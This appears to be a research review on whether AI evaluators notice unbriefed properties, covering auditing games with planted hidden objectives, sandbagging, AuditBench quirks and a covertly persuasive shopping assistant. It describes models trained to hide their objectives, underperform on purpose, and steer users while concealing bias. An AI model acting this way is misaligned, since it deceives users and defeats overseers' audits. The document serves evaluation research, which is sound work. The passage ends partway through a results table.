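# Whether evaluators detect properties of AI systems they were not briefed on or trained to recognise

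## What it means to detect a property nobody told you to look for

Developers and outside organisations examine AI systems for unwanted behaviour before and after release. They run fixed tests, hold long conversations with the system, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and ask people or other models to score its answers. Most of this work ends in a report that lists problems. The evaluators had a definition and a test for some of those problems before they started, but readers can easily assume that the report covers all other problems too. Suppose experienced testers spend two weeks with a model and write nothing about flattery, the fault for which OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. A reader will tend to conclude that the model does not flatter, even if none of the testers had flattery in mind. How reliable that conclusion is depends on how often evaluators detect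 things that nobody described to them and that they have never practised recognising.

In this report, an evaluator is any person or model that examines an AI system and reports on it. Auditors investigate a system over many steps and form hypotheses as they go. Red-teamers try to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour. Raters score or label outputs they are given, and a judge model is a language model that does the same. These roles differ in how much evidence the evaluator can gather. A rater has only the outputs provided, while an auditor who suspects something can set up a situation to test it. A close counterpart in personnel selection is the assessor, who watches job candidates perform exercises and rates them on defined dimensions. Assessors will come up often because psychologists have studied them for decades.

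The target property is the behaviour, tendency or objective that an evaluation is meant to reveal. Testers can observe some target properties directly. For example, if a model names the same brand in every answer about running shoes, a tester can count the mentions. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful, is harder to detect. A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer when the user objects, praise a weak essay, or agree with whatever political view the user has just expressed. Each of these replies could have an innocent explanation, such as reconsideration or politeness, so no single reply is enough to establish sycophancy. Sycophancy is therefore a construct, a property that people infer from several kinds of behaviour and never observe directly.

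### Briefing, training and expertise

Briefing an evaluator means telling her which property to look for. Training her means giving her practice in recognising that property, with examples and feedback. She can have both, only one, or neither, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Not briefed on sycophancy | Briefed on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Not trained** | A contractor spends an afternoon with a chat assistant under the instruction "write down anything that worries you". | The same contractor gets one more line: "check whether it agrees with users who are wrong". She has never seen a worked example. |
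| **Trained** | A tester spent last month labelling transcripts for sycophancy, with corrections after every batch. She now gets a new assistant and the instruction "write down anything that worries you". | The same tester gets the new assistant and the extra line. |

People confuse briefing with training partly because the two tend to happen together. Training an evaluator to recognise sycophancy also tells her that sycophancy exists and that somebody cares about it. But a briefing only narrows her search, while training is supposed to correct her idea of the property. If she has only been briefed and thinks sycophancy means compliments, she will look for compliments and miss the assistant that quietly abandons a correct answer.

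The trained but unbriefed tester is the interesting case for anyone who hopes that evaluators will find what nobody mentioned to them. But a trainer needs examples of the property and a right answer to give feedback against, so somebody must have named the property first. When nobody has described a property, every evaluator is in the position of the contractor with the open instruction, however much training she has had on other things. "Nobody told you to look for it" can therefore mean that the property is known to the field but absent from the instructions, or that it is new to everybody. An experimenter can easily stage the first situation, but the second is much harder to study because the experimenter has to know the property to score the result.

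General expertise is distinct from both briefing and training, so an expert can be unbriefed and untrained for a particular property. A security engineer with fifteen years of experience, for example, may never have heard of sycophancy in language models, or may know the word but never have sorted sycophantic transcripts from merely courteous ones.

The clearest evidence that training and professional background have separate effects on rating accuracy comes from personnel selection. *Trade-offs between assessor team size and assessor expertise in affecting rating accuracy* (Wirz, Melchers and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed ratings from 383 people who had watched the same four videotaped candates give a sales presentation. The raters were 158 managers, who averaged more than eleven years of work experience, and 225 advanced psychology students. None had served as an assessor before. An earlier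 experiment had randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of assessor training or to a control session in which they rated a practice video without feedback. One kind was frame-of-reference training, which teaches a shared standard for rating each dimension of performance. Actors played the candidates from scripts that fixed how well each one performed on three dimensions, so the researchers could compare the ratings with a true score. They then simulated teams of up to ten assessors and measured how closely each team's average ratings followed the scripts.

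Of the three factors varied in the experiment, training had the strongest effect on accuracy, ahead of team size. Professional background had no significant main effect, but it did matter in some comparisons. Larger teams made up for missing training only when the assessors were from psychology, and the earlier analysis of the same data had found managers more accurate than students. A more important limit for the present question is that everyone, including the control group, rated candidates on three dimensions the experimenters had named. The study therefore belongs in the briefed column of the table, and it does not estimate how much training or experience helps someone who does not know what to rate.

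### The stages of detection

"The evaluator missed it" can describe several quite different failures. It helps to split detection into four stages:

1. The property shows itself in the system's behaviour while the evaluator is looking.
2. The evaluator notices that something is there.
3. She names it correctly.
4. She reports it.

A tester who asks only neutral factual questions may never trigger sycophancy. If she pushes back on a correct answer and the assistant gives way, she may not notice the change, or she may take it for an inconsistency or a bug. Even if she recognises it as sycophancy, she may leave it out of the report because it seems trivial or outside the scope of the job.

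The chance that all four happen is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the stages before it having succeeded:

P(detected) = P(shows) × P(notices, if it shows) × P(names, if she notices) × P(reports, if she names)

With made-up values of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.12. Each stage succeeds at least half the time, but only about one examination in eight ends with the property correctly named in the report. If training raised the chance of correct naming from 0.5 to 0.9, overall detection would rise to about 0.22, a large relative gain that still leaves most cases missed. Even perfect noticing, naming and reporting would raise it only to 0.6, because the property never appears in the other 40% of examinations. The stages need not be independent, since each term is conditional on the earlier ones. Using the formula also requires deciding what counts as success.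 For example, an evaluator who writes "something about the tone bothers me" has reported without naming, and a scoring rule must count that as a hit, a miss or something in between.

This way of dividing the problem comes from personality psychology. In 1995 David Funder proposed the Realistic Accuracy Model to explain how people judge each other's character correctly. In his model, accuracy depends on the availability, detection and utilisation of relevant behavioural cues. His later textbook treatment, *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton), presents four hurdles and illustrates them with courage. A courageous person must first meet a situation that calls for courage, such as a burning building with a family inside, and act on it (relevance). The judge must be in a position to see the rescue (availability). She must notice it, which she may not if she is distracted or has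 broken her glasses (detection). Then she must interpret it as a sign of courage (utilisation). If any hurdle is not cleared, the judgement fails. *The Realistic Accuracy Model* (Letzring, 2019) likewise treats each stage as necessary and the stages as multiplicative.

Funder's model fits AI evaluation closely but not exactly. "The property shows itself" combines relevance and availability, since behaviour that occurs only in conversations the evaluator never sees is no use to her. Noticing corresponds to detection, and naming to utilisation. Reporting has no counterpart in the model, which ends once the judge has made up her mind, but an evaluation needs this step because it has a client.

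Funder's model began from the contested assumption that traits are real attributes of people. According to W. W. Norton's chapter, many psychologists avoided research on accuracy for about thirty years, partly because they could not see who would decide which judgement was right. Any answer seemed to pit one person's opinion against another's. Funder replied that a researcher can check whether several kinds of evidence converge, chiefly whether judges agree with one another and whether their judgements predict what the person later does. The same objection applies to sycophancy, because scoring an evaluator requires knowing whether the AI model is sycophantic. AI researchers can do something that psychologists mostly cannot, which is to build a model organism, a model deliberately given a known property, and see who finds it. However, they can be certain only of which property they tried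 to give the model, not that it has that property.

Funder also pointed out that efforts to improve judges have traditionally tried to make them reason better, which addresses only utilisation, and that there may be more to gain earlier in the chain. The best situation for judging a trait is one that brings it out, so behaviour at a party is more revealing than behaviour on a bus, where nearly everybody just sits there. A red-teamer can create a more revealing situation by staging a disagreement with the assistant, but to do this on purpose she needs some idea of which trait she is after. An unbriefed evaluator has to find the right situation by luck or by trying many kinds. The judge's presence can also suppress the evidence, as when employees hide mistakes from a boss who explodes at bad news. If a model behaved better whenever it recognised a test, its evaluators would have the same problem,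 and practice at reading transcripts would not help them.

Detection depends on the property and the system under examination as well as on the evaluator. Judges agree much more about visible traits such as talkativeness than about inner habits such as worrying. In a study of 380 participants reported in the same chapter, Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz estimated that accuracy varied more across the people being judged (a spread of 0.20) than across the judges (0.04). Training evaluators could still help, because small differences between existing judges don't limit how much practice could improve them. But the finding suggests caution about results from a single AI system, since another system might be much easier or harder to judge.

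### Hits, false alarms and d′

The stages explain how an evaluator can miss a property that is present, but she can also report one that is absent. A measure of skill has to account for both errors. The hit rate is the share of cases with the property that she flags, and the miss rate is the share of those cases that she doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the property that she flags. A hit rate alone is weak evidence of skill, because an evaluator who calls every transcript sycophantic has a hit rate of 100%.

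Signal detection theory, which grew up around problems such as picking a signal out of noise, combines the two rates. Imagine that each transcript produces some level of suspicion in the evaluator. Sycophantic transcripts produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some sycophantic transcripts look harmless, and some harmless ones look bad. Each group forms a bell curve along the scale of suspicion. The evaluator flags whatever lies above her personal threshold. Her ability to discriminate is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, and this is the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"):

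d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% is at the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. z(0.10) is about −1.28, z(0.35) about −0.39 and z(0.80) about 0.84. A d′ of zero means the evaluator flags both kinds of case equally often and so cannot tell them apart.

One hypothetical evaluator catches 50% of sycophantic transcripts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, which gives a d′ of 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. Another catches 80% and wrongly flags 35%, for a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.39), or about 1.23. The second discriminates no better than the first, and her much higher hit rate comes from reporting more readily. Percentage correct is also misleading here, because on a set of transcripts of which half are sycophantic, the first evaluator is right 70% of the time and the second 72.5%. *Is This Within Reach?*, a study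 of how people with brain damage judge whether an object is close enough to grasp, uses d′-style measures because the same percentage of correct judgements can come from a liberal tendency to say yes or from a conservative one, and sensitivity is conceptually independent of that tendency.

Briefing and training may affect detection differently. Telling an evaluator to look for sycophancy may only lower her threshold for reporting it, which raises both her hits and her false alarms. If training has taught her to recognise sycophancy, it should raise d′, her ability to distinguish systems that have the property from those that don't. An experimenter can separate the two effects only by including systems without the property, because a test in which every model has a planted flaw gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

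A low hit rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose unbriefed auditors mention sycophancy in 10% of the models that have it and in 1% of those that do not. They miss nine cases in ten, but their d′ is about 1.04, not far below that of the two evaluators above. They may be able to see the property perfectly well and have a very high bar for bringing it up unasked. (Figures this close to zero are fragile. One or two extra false alarms would move d′ a lot, the formula gives no finite answer at exactly 0% or 100%, and it assumes that both bell curves are equally wide.)

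Agreement between raters does not show that they have detected a property, because raters who rely on the same misleading cue will agree with each other and all be wrong. In an experiment described in W. W. Norton's chapter, Blackman and Funder showed judges between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation. Agreement among the judges hardly changed (a correlation of 0.24 at the start and 0.26 at the end), while their agreement with the targets' self-descriptions, the measure of accuracy, rose from 0.21 to 0.27.

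## Searching a model without a hypothesis: auditing games and automated auditors

In an auditing game, one team secretly builds a model organism, other teams investigate it, and the builders compare the resulting reports with what they planted. The papers call the builders the red team and the investigators the blue team, but "builders" and "auditors" are less confusing because a red-teamer is an evaluator.

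### A model with a hidden objective

The most detailed test of unbriefed auditors took place at the AI developer Anthropic in 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how four teams of researchers investigated a model whose builders had given it a hidden objective. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models.

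The objective is based on a weakness in how developers train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to imitate those ratings, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, which a chat model could learn to exploit. The builders wanted a model that would do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even where users would dislike it. They called this reward-model sycophancy. It resembles ordinary sycophancy, except that the model adapts its answers to the reward model instead of the user.

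The builders began by inventing 52 biases for reward models. These included preferring recipes that contain chocolate, Python code that ignores the language's usual naming style, and answers that give a country's population in brackets whenever they mention the country. Another was penalising answers that tell the user to see a doctor. A language model wrote many fake blog posts, paper abstracts and company memos that presented the biases as the findings of an Oxford study, and the builders continued Claude's training on those documents. Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its reasons, because without that step it sometimes admitted them when asked.

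Marks and colleagues then tested what the model had learned. It had started to act on the five biases they had held back from training. A version trained without the fake documents barely changed, acting on those biases 20% of the time, up from 17%. The full model also adopted new biases first introduced in news articles in its prompt. Neither result would be expected if it had merely learned 47 separate habits. A few examples of the held-back biases had slipped into one of the training sets, but the model still generalised when the researchers left out that stage of training.

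### What the auditors knew

A strict information barrier separated the builders from the auditors, who received a one-line outline of the training stages and nothing about the objective. The auditors were told to act as pre-release auditors at a fictional company and to spend about a day on an open-ended investigation into concerning behaviours. The company would then "discover" one odd behaviour, and the auditors would have about two more days to explain it and list other behaviours with the same cause. Teams earned a point for each correct item and lost a point for each unrelated one, which discouraged them from listing every oddity they had seen.

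The model often ended a poem with a stanza about the poem itself. This odd behaviour came from one of the five biases that the builders had held back, so none of the chat examples given to the auditors showed it.

To pass, a report had to attribute the poems to the exploitation of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases (at least 47 of the 52). This standard was demanding, since a team that accurately described forty strange habits but blamed them on careless training would have failed.

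| Team | Access | What led to the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Inspecting the model's internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Cataloguing odd behaviour, then inspecting features | 31 |
| 3 | Same, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompting tricks, then keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send messages and read replies | Never found it | More than 70 |

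The hours measure how long a team took to discover that the model had information about reward-model biases, not how long it took to finish its report. The rest of the work was then easy, since a team could search the training data for the other biases or ask the model to list them.

### How three teams found the cause

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features, each tending to be active on one kind of text. An auditor can infer what a feature represents by looking up the training passages on which it is most active.

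A single researcher on Team 1 fed the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features active at the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on the fake documents about reward models. The whole search took 90 minutes.

The researcher had taken the phrase "potentially concerning" from the game's instructions. Marks and colleagues later found that the sparse autoencoder was not needed. They ran an ordinary semantic search over the training data, using the same sentence as the query, and one of the fake documents was the 20th closest match among 4.5 million sequences. Only one sequence in 10,000 was fake. The instruction to look for concerning behaviour gave almost no information about what to look for, but it worked as a search term because the data happened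 to contain documents about AI systems behaving badly.

Team 2 used a slower method. Its members chatted with the model, listed behaviour that seemed strange, and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. By examining related features, they found a formatting tag that the builders had failed to remove from 44 of about 70,000 training examples. They used the tag to write the opening words of the model's answers and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling, which brought out more odd behaviour. When they put the behaviours they had found into a single prompt, the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model biases.

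Team 3, which had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, prefilled the model's answers with what looked like private notes about things it should not mention. In hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study. They planned to search the training data for those words but first searched for two personal names from another training example, and one of the names led them to a fake document. This was partly luck, because the language model that wrote the documents tended to reuse the same fictional names, but the planned search would also have worked.

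### False leads and a near miss

These accounts leave out most of the dead ends. Two teams spent time on the fact that the model gave the current year as 2025, a side effect of the dates in the fake documents. Some teams noticed that the model kept inserting atomic numbers and national populations, and searched those figures for encoded messages. The insertions were among the planted habits, so the auditors had noticed the right behaviour but misunderstood it, which is a failure at the naming stage.

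Team 3 also sampled text from the model without a prompt, but nobody on the team noticed that a few of the long outputs briefly mentioned reward-model biases. The team found the answer another way. In a later test, 2.4% of such unprompted samples revealed information about the biases.

Team 4 worked for more than 70 researcher-hours but never identified the cause, and it listed at most seven of the 52 behaviours (fewer than 15%). It came close at least once, when its members asked the model to rate itself for sycophancy from 1 to 10 and the average answer was 8.5. An auditor who knows only the ordinary meaning of the word would take this to mean that the model flatters users, and would look for that. Team 4 could have found the answer by asking about the Oxford study, because the model would describe the biases in detail to anyone who did, and Team 3 had learned of the study from the model's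 replies alone. Marks and colleagues think Team 4 failed because there were too many possible explanations. For example, it could not rule out that the developer had simply trained the model to show each behaviour, though seeing the training data would have given it strong evidence against this.

### What four teams can show

The game showed that expert auditors without a briefing can find a hidden objective and trace its cause, at least under favourable conditions. It provides little evidence of how often they would. Three of the four teams succeeded, but even if the teams had been independent draws from the same pool, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%.

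The teams were also not comparable. Team 4 had less access than the others, came from outside Anthropic and had one day for the second part instead of two, so its failure cannot be attributed to limited access alone. The shorter second part probably mattered least, since the other teams all made their discovery during the first. The contrast between 1.5 and 31 hours is even weaker evidence, because Team 1's time is that of its fastest member, who was singled out after solving the problem. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but on the first morning one member, working from New York, solved the problem before most of the California-based team was awake, and the organisers then divided the team in two.

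The auditors also knew that there was something to find. Their instructions referred to the design of the model organism and to answers that the builders believed correct. A post for general readers, also titled *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, says the auditors knew only that something was wrong with the model. An auditor of a real system has to consider that nothing may be wrong, which may affect when she stops looking and how much evidence she wants before reporting. No team received a clean model, so the game does not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. The post also says that access to training data was crucial to the result, and warns that a real system's faults may not be explained by any small set of documents.

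### A briefed team that could not tell the models apart

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a later game at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Unlike the Anthropic teams, the auditors knew they were looking for a specific property, sandbagging. A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities, for example by doing worse on a test of dangerous skills than it could. The auditors had to say which of five models were sandbagging and on which tests.

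Two of the five models were sandbagging and three were benign. The builders could prove that a model was sandbagging by adding a secret trigger to the prompt, which raised its score by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. A benign model had to score within five points of the model it was made from. The builders could also add harmless oddities to any model, such as switching languages mid-answer, to test whether the auditors would mistake them for sandbagging. Each side had three or four people. The auditors could compare the models with a weaker one they knew to be honest, and a referee judged their evidence.

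In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further. They did not learn their results between the two phases. The table shows their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
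|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were right about one of the five models. They had flagged every benign model and cleared Cedar, a sandbagging model, which they called the only one that should be deployed. After the second phase, they were right about two. They now flagged Cedar and no longer suspected Maple, which was benign, but they also no longer suspected Oak, which was sandbagging. In both phases they flagged half of the sandbagging models and a larger share of the benign ones, so their judgements showed no ability to tell the two kinds apart.

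With only five models, these proportions are very rough. The confidence figures are probably inflated, because the rules required auditors to report at least 90% confidence on a sandbagging model to win. Time also limited the auditors, who did not train Yew or train Oak on the one test where it was sandbagging. Later analysis suggests that this training would probably have corrected both judgements.

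The auditors flagged four of the five models in the first phase, as one would expect if a briefing makes evaluators quicker to flag a model but no better at telling which models have the property. The game cannot confirm this explanation because no unbriefed team examined the same models. It does show that knowing a property's name and definition is not enough when a determined opponent has built the test cases. In an easier practice round, where the builders made only a token effort, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, although the auditors missed one sandbagging model.

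The most effective technique was to train a model on a single correct worked example from the test it seemed to be failing, which restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The AI Security Institute's short account of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, notes that the promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get. Many outside evaluators, like Team 4 in the Anthropic game, can only send messages and read replies, and methods limited to that access were largely ineffective here.

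### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start every audit without any memory of earlier ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used this to run more than 11,000 audits of models with planted behaviours.

Their test set consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours by two different methods, and combined each method with either lighter or stronger training against confessing to it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a particular setting. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everybody else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

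The auditor, which the researchers call an investigator agent, is a second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it to identify the planted behaviour, but not what that behaviour might be. It can write the target's background instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. In 12 of the 13 configurations it has one additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must submit ten predictions. A judge model counts the audit as a success if any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and configuration.

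With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Each used another language model to write a varied batch of prompts, run them on the target and return the results. One batch consisted of plain text passages for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that inspect or alter the target's internal activity helped on some models, but none matched the best prompting tools. One of them, which pushes the target's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

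These rates can make the agent look more accurate than it is, because an audit can succeed even if nine of its ten predictions are wrong. A successful audit may therefore have a precision of only 10%, and a client who received the list would have to work out which entry was true. There were again no clean targets, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. On a clean model the agent would still have to submit ten predictions, and all of them would be wrong unless the base model happened to have the quirks they described.

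Success rates also differed widely between behaviours, and the differences are informative about the first stage of detection. Using conversation alone, the agent reliably found flattery, which appears in ordinary replies. It found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it identified the model that defers to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64 (27%). Such deference is the form of sycophancy that matters most for accuracy. The agent may have made too few mistaken claims for the model to agree with.

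When the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that expands brief instructions into long test conversations, its success rate rose to 41 of 64 for deference but fell to 37 of 64 for animal welfare. Petri's standard instructions concentrate on a fairly narrow set of situations, many of them high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, so the agent improved on some behaviours and got worse on others. Its overall success rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than without the summaries.

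### How the test material affects the result

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as most of the tools. They trained half of the target models on example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other half on documents that described it, much as the model in the Anthropic game had learned about reward-model biases. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on document-trained models with the lighter training against confession, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger version. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

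The tools were also less effective on harder targets. The plain-text tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with conversation alone, and no tool improved its result by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The hit rate in an auditing game therefore depends partly on the model organisms. Nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best imitates faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target. They also suspect that all of their models may be easier to audit than naturally faulty ones, because brief training on a single behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model. If so, even the 22.2% could be optimistic. The Anthropic game was probably also relatively easy, because the key facts were written out in the training data.

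Model organisms can also have quirks that their builders did not put in. Llama had some before the researchers modified it, and an agent that correctly reported one of them would have received no credit. Scoring a search for unknown properties against a known list unavoidably counts real discoveries missing from the list as errors.

### Why evidence does not always help the agent

Several tools revealed clear evidence of the planted behaviour but did not raise the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it to three problems.

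The agent often hardly used the tool. When it had the plain-text tool but no helper model to write the prompts, it never used the tool in two thirds of audits. When it could prefill the target's answers, it tended to supply words that the target would probably have produced anyway. Without helper models, the agent's success rate with the three tools that had done best was about 35%, no better than with conversation alone, so nearly all of the improvement came from the helper models.

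Noisy tools also distracted the agent from productive work. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it otherwise did, and in half of these audits it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The honesty tool was worse because it often made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up these false confessions. Human teams had similarly searched atomic numbers for coded messages, although the behaviour they were following up was real.

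The third problem was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are very closely related to this behaviour, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another target became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mislabelled it as sycophancy, a behaviour it was already familiar with.

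Better evidence sometimes led to the right answer. One target was sceptical of regulation, but only when discussing particular laws on AI. On the easiest version of this target, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 audits with conversation alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about governance prompted it to ask about AI policy. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, the agent got the decisive clue by having the target write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried the same introduction with different employers and saw that the target responded differently. On the versions with lighter training against confession, this raised the agent's success to 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

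In both cases the clue suggested a topic or situation, and the agent then ran its own test. An unbriefed evaluator most needs clues like these, which suggests that tools that supply them partly substitute for a briefing. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might need less help. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the advantage of ready-made prompts to shrink as agents improve.

### What a fuller briefing changes

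If the agent struggles because it does not know which situations to create, more information about the property should help. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with Petri, in which an auditor model invents a situation and plays it out with a target model. Judge models then score the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour of interest.

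Every auditor in the experiment was briefed with a description of the behaviour, but the researchers varied what else they provided. Some auditors got nothing more, some could browse a real software project to make their scenarios more lifelike, and others could read transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a benchmark for a similar behaviour, along with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The behaviours were compliance with harmful instructions, sycophancy (here, supporting a bad change to a program under pressure from the user) and reward hacking (using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks). The researchers used two auditor models and two targets, and planned 20 audits for each combination of behaviour, auditor-target pair and resource.

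Only reward hacking showed a consistent effect. The table gives the average scores.

| Auditor and target | Description only | With software project | With transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

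Scores rose by at least three points in every row when auditors were given the transcripts, but Slater and colleagues found that the abstract alone produced most of that increase. The auditors apparently benefited mainly from a better description of the behaviour and the conditions that provoke it, and learned little from the target's record.

The result did not hold when the task was worded differently. Slater's team reused, word for word, five instructions for auditing reward hacking that Kissane and colleagues had written for an earlier study. With these instructions, the benefit of the transcripts disappeared in the scores given by Slater's team's own judges. Kissane's coarser yes-or-no grading suggested a benefit, but it was not statistically significant. One possible explanation is that the extra material helps only when the original description leaves out something important, but the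 experiment did not test this.

All of the auditors had a description, so the study compares a short briefing with a fuller one and cannot estimate the effect of having none. Its scores measure how much misbehaviour an auditor drew out, not whether the auditor recognised it, so the study concerns the first stage of detection, when the property shows itself. At that stage, small changes in what an auditor is told can raise a score from near the bottom of the scale to a high one, with the target model unchanged.

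The resources had no consistent effect, but the choice of auditor still affected the scores. DeepSeek's average sycophancy score ranged from 4.1 to 7.6 depending on the auditor and what it had read. A reader's impression of how sycophantic the model is could therefore vary considerably with which average they saw.

### Testing for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it

Auditors may suspect the right property and still never create the situation that brings it out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a way round this. They train the model briefly on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but allow only a small random share of its adjustable parameters to change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context tends to pick it up under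 this restriction, while a model without it struggles. The measure is a ratio:

recovered elicitability = (behaviour score after restricted training) ÷ (behaviour score after unrestricted training)

A value near 1 means the restriction hardly mattered, which suggests the behaviour was already there. The share of parameters that can change has to be chosen carefully, however, because no model learns anything if it is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large, so the difference between models disappears.

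In the main experiment, the researchers built five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model misbehaved, for instance by endorsing a user's faulty reasoning, only when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies, and the other never did. Ten standard techniques for extracting secrets, including prefilling, could not distinguish the two models in a pair, but restricted training could. Restricted training also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model of the same family, although the researchers had selected those seven because they showed their behaviour clearly.

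They obtained a similar result with a fault nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that led an openly available model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to claim it had run code when it had not. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the ratio for this behaviour was 0.64. For two behaviours the same search had failed to find, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the ratio was 0.00.

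Auditors using this method don't have to guess the trigger, but they still need a hypothesis about the behaviour and examples of it. The examples need not match the model's behaviour exactly. For the AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used replies that dismissed safety checks and urged the rapid release of powerful models, and the test still worked. They do not know how much the examples can differ from the behaviour before the test fails. They also have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and they tried only a handful of candidate behaviours on each model, whereas a real audit would have to try many.

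## Noticing: how often people see covert steering in a conversation

Even when a test elicits a behaviour, the evaluator still has to notice it, often while doing something else, such as checking whether an answer is correct. Much of the evidence on whether people notice comes from experiments in which an AI system tried to steer ordinary users through text they could see, and researchers looked for signs that the users had noticed the steering.

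It is hard to measure how often people notice covert steering. Asking them afterwards may prompt them to look back and find something suspicious. If researchers instead let people mark suspicious messages during the conversation, they count only those who noticed something, thought it worth marking and marked it. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

### A shopping assistant with books to promote

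Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, report two experiments with 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. They published their predictions and planned analysis for both in advance. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one, which they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored". In the chat, each search returned five books, one of them sponsored.

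The experiments had five conditions. Two relied on placement alone. In one, the search page listed sponsored books first, and in the other, the chat assistant showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the third, the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose the sponsored book and never to disclose that aim. In the fourth, they also told it to be subtle enough that people would not notice any bias. In the fifth, the assistant had the same instruction to persuade, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.

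Participants then answered a survey question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes looked through a list of everything the system had recommended to them and picked the books they thought it had favoured. The detection score is the share of a person's picks that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy of those who did | Detection score |
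|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
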